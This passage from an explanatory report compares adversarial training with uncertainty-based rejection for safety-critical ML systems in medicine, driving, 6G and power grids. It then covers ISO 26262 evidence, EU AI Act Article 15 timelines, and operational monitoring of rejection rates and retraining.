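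Uncertainty can also guide training. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), which detects weak hearts in children from electrical recordings, computes the entropy of every training example in each round and trains only on the most uncertain examples and their attacked versions. This is a sensible way to focus training, but it doesn't add a rejection rule.

### Driving, radio and electricity demand

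*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested both kinds of defence on a model that predicts where other cars will go. The attack deceives the car's laser scanner so that another car appears slightly out of place. Ten more epochs of training on attacked examples reduced the attack's success only from 40% to 35%, and raised the average error in clean scenes from 2.18 to 2.22 metres. A detector that looks for inconsistencies over time flagged 4 of 400 attack scenes. The study recommends checking whether the reported movements are physically possible for a car, which is an outside check that an attacker can't easily control.

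Some defences do harm when the attack is very weak. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by altering the image of the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack shifted the estimated distance by 34 metres on average. Randomly resizing and padding the image cut this to 5 metres. Random noise, which a driver would meet far more often than such an attack, shifted the estimate by only 0.14 metres at a range of 60 to 80 metres, but adding the same defence produced an error of 24 metres.

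*AD$^2$* (2026) used a driving simulator to test its detector for attacks that inject false signals into a car's cameras. Disturbing only some of the frames made driving much worse. The attackers didn't know about the detector, and switching to a safe mode after an alarm is still future work, so whether detection prevents crashes has not yet been measured.

In radio networks, a model can predict which narrow beam will reach a phone. *Security Concerns on Machine Learning Solutions for 6G Networks* (2021) found that an adversarially trained model under a one-step attack, which is a weak test, performed almost as well as an undefended model that was not attacked. For the same task, *Explainable and Robust Millimeter Wave Beam Alignment for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2025) scores the credibility of each prediction by comparing the input's internal features with those of similar training examples.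 *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) uses the same method against a jammer who sends misleading signals. These studies test the two defences separately, so they don't show which is better. Rejecting predictions with low credibility looks attractive here because the base station can try more beams instead, which takes a little more time but endangers nobody.

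Rejection is less useful in electricity forecasting because the grid operator still needs a forecast. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) attacked a piecewise linear network, for which an optimisation program can find the worst allowed change exactly, whereas PGD only approximates it. Adversarial training more than halved the error on attacked inputs and increased the error on clean ones by only 1%. This is one of the better results for adversarial training in practice, although it covers one type of network and one attack budget.

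None of these applied studies tested a combined system against an attacker with full knowledge of both defences. This is the most important test for a safety-critical system, so its developers will have to run it themselves.

### Evidence for a safety assessor

Safety engineers assess whole systems. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that nobody can make a neural network safe in isolation, because safety depends on what the car, train or aircraft does with the network's output. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, set safety goals, and give each goal a level from A to D that determines how strict the work must be.

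The standard separates measures taken during design, which prevent failures, from mechanisms that detect failures in use and react to them. Adversarial training is a design measure. Aravantinos and Schlicht place uncertainty estimation with the mechanisms, and ask for a list of possible faults, a way to detect each one, and a reaction. The faults have to be specific enough to link to a hazard, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car" rather than "wrong prediction".

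A mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it detects. Engineers usually measure it on random hardware faults, which don't adapt to the detector. Because attackers do adapt, 90% coverage on ordinary errors is weak evidence of coverage against attacks. An assessor should therefore ask for separate figures for natural faults and for an informed attacker.

A useful file of evidence would contain:

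- the attacker assumed, with the perturbation budget and the reasons for choosing it
- accuracy on clean inputs and robust accuracy, from tests of the exact version in use
- selective risk and coverage at the actual threshold, under attacks that lower the uncertainty and attacks that raise it
- detection rates for each dangerous fault, instead of one average
- the code and settings of the attacks, so that someone else can repeat them
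- a test of the fallback, including how long it takes and what happens when many rejections arrive at once

*Article 15*, a checklist for the EU's AI Act from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no questions about whether error rates and limits are documented and whether there are reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer "yes" after testing against only a weak attack, so the assessor has to read the reports as well.

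### What the law requires

Article 15 of the AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Robustness may include "backup or fail-safe plans", and a rejection rule fits this category. The article also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The wording allows either defence or both, and it sets no minimum score.

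These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Switching an older system to adversarial training might count as a significant change, so a provider should check first.

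Technical standards could define "appropriate" robustness, and a provider who follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared by then, on quality management. Nolte and colleagues' *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also finds legal and technical shortcomings in the Act's article on robustness. For now, a provider has to choose its own tests and be able to justify them.

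A provider can go through the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and record which attacks it tested, which it ruled out and why. The taxonomy, which is not binding, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of learning they target. In its terms, getting a wrong answer accepted is an attack on integrity, and flooding the reviewers is an attack on availability.

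Medical devices stay under both the AI Act and their own regulations, and the 2028 date applies to them. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that the Commission may drop AI Act requirements that medical rules already cover. Team-NB, which represents the organisations that certify medical devices in Europe, expects one combined assessment for both sets of rules. The AI Act applies less directly to civil aviation. Under the 2026 regulation, whoever writes the detailed aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account when an AI system is a safety component. The regulation also narrows that term to exclude AI features that only add convenience or efficiency.

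### Watching the rejection rate

Once the system is running, the rejection rate is the easiest thing to watch. In the daily example, about 100 rejections are normal, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 70 or above 130. Real inputs arrive in related groups, such as a morning of foggy images, so limits based on the system's own history are better. A fall matters as much as a rise, because it may mean that someone is suppressing the uncertainty estimate or that a software update has broken it.

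But the informed attacker in the example caused only 109 alarms, so the operator also has to check accepted predictions. On a day like that one, 90 of the 9,891 accepted inputs are attacked. If staff check 100 of the accepted inputs at random each day, they have about a 60% chance of picking at least one attacked input. Over five such days the chance is 99%. The checks will also find ordinary mistakes, so someone has to examine each error for signs of tampering.

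Operators can also send known attacks through the system regularly, keeping the results out of real decisions. If the rule used to flag 45 out of 50 and now flags 30, something has changed. This tests only attacks the operator already has, so the set needs updating as new ones appear.

### Handling floods of rejections

If an attacker raises the uncertainty on 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs, the rule produces about 2,080 alarms, which would take 173 hours to review at five minutes each. If the operators then raise the threshold to make the queue manageable, wrong answers that the rule used to reject will pass, which may be what the attacker wants.

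It is safer to keep the threshold and have reviewers take the cases with the most serious consequences first. The operator can also limit how many inputs one sender may submit. If many rejected inputs come from the same source or look alike, one investigation may settle all of them. Adversarial training helps too. Ledda and colleagues found that an attacker can shift a robust model's uncertainty only within a limited range. The operator should also decide in advance what to do when the queue is full. A hospital, for example, may go back to reading every scan without the model for a day.

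### Resetting thresholds and retraining

A natural shift in the data can raise the rejection rate just as a flood does. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the rejection rate rises from 1% to 6%, the operator should first measure accuracy on a few hundred scans with known diagnoses from the new machine. If accuracy hasn't changed, the rule is rejecting good predictions and the operator can raise the threshold. If accuracy has fallen, the rejections are justified, and raising the threshold would hide the problem.

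Uncertainty thresholds should not adjust automatically to incoming data, because an attacker could send inputs that make the model slightly more uncertain each week until the system treats them as normal. The inputs used to reset a threshold have to come from a trusted source, and the known attacks are worth rerunning afterwards.

Retraining always requires a new threshold, because adversarial training changes the model's confidence. Adversarial training can also damage the ranking the rule depends on, as *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* found for several methods, so the team should measure selective risk and coverage again after every update.

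If the new training data includes the system's own accepted predictions, the 90 wrong answers in the example become wrong labels. Article 15 requires providers to reduce such feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Training only on the cases that people reviewed avoids the wrong labels, but those are the uncertain cases, so the new model would see too few ordinary ones. Adding the randomly checked predictions makes the data more representative.

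Several signs suggest that a defence has stopped working:

- Random checks find more errors among accepted predictions, while the rejection rate stays the same.
- The rule flags fewer of the known attacks.
- Reviewers find that nearly all rejected predictions were right, which may mean an uncertainty attack or a threshold that no longer suits the data.
- Errors come mainly from one sender, device or location.
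- Many inputs have uncertainty just below the threshold. An attacker who stops as soon as an input passes would leave this pattern.

None of these is proof of an attack, and a broken sensor can cause most of them. In either case, operators can respond the same way at first, by sending the affected inputs to the fallback, keeping copies of them, and returning to automatic decisions only after someone has found the cause.
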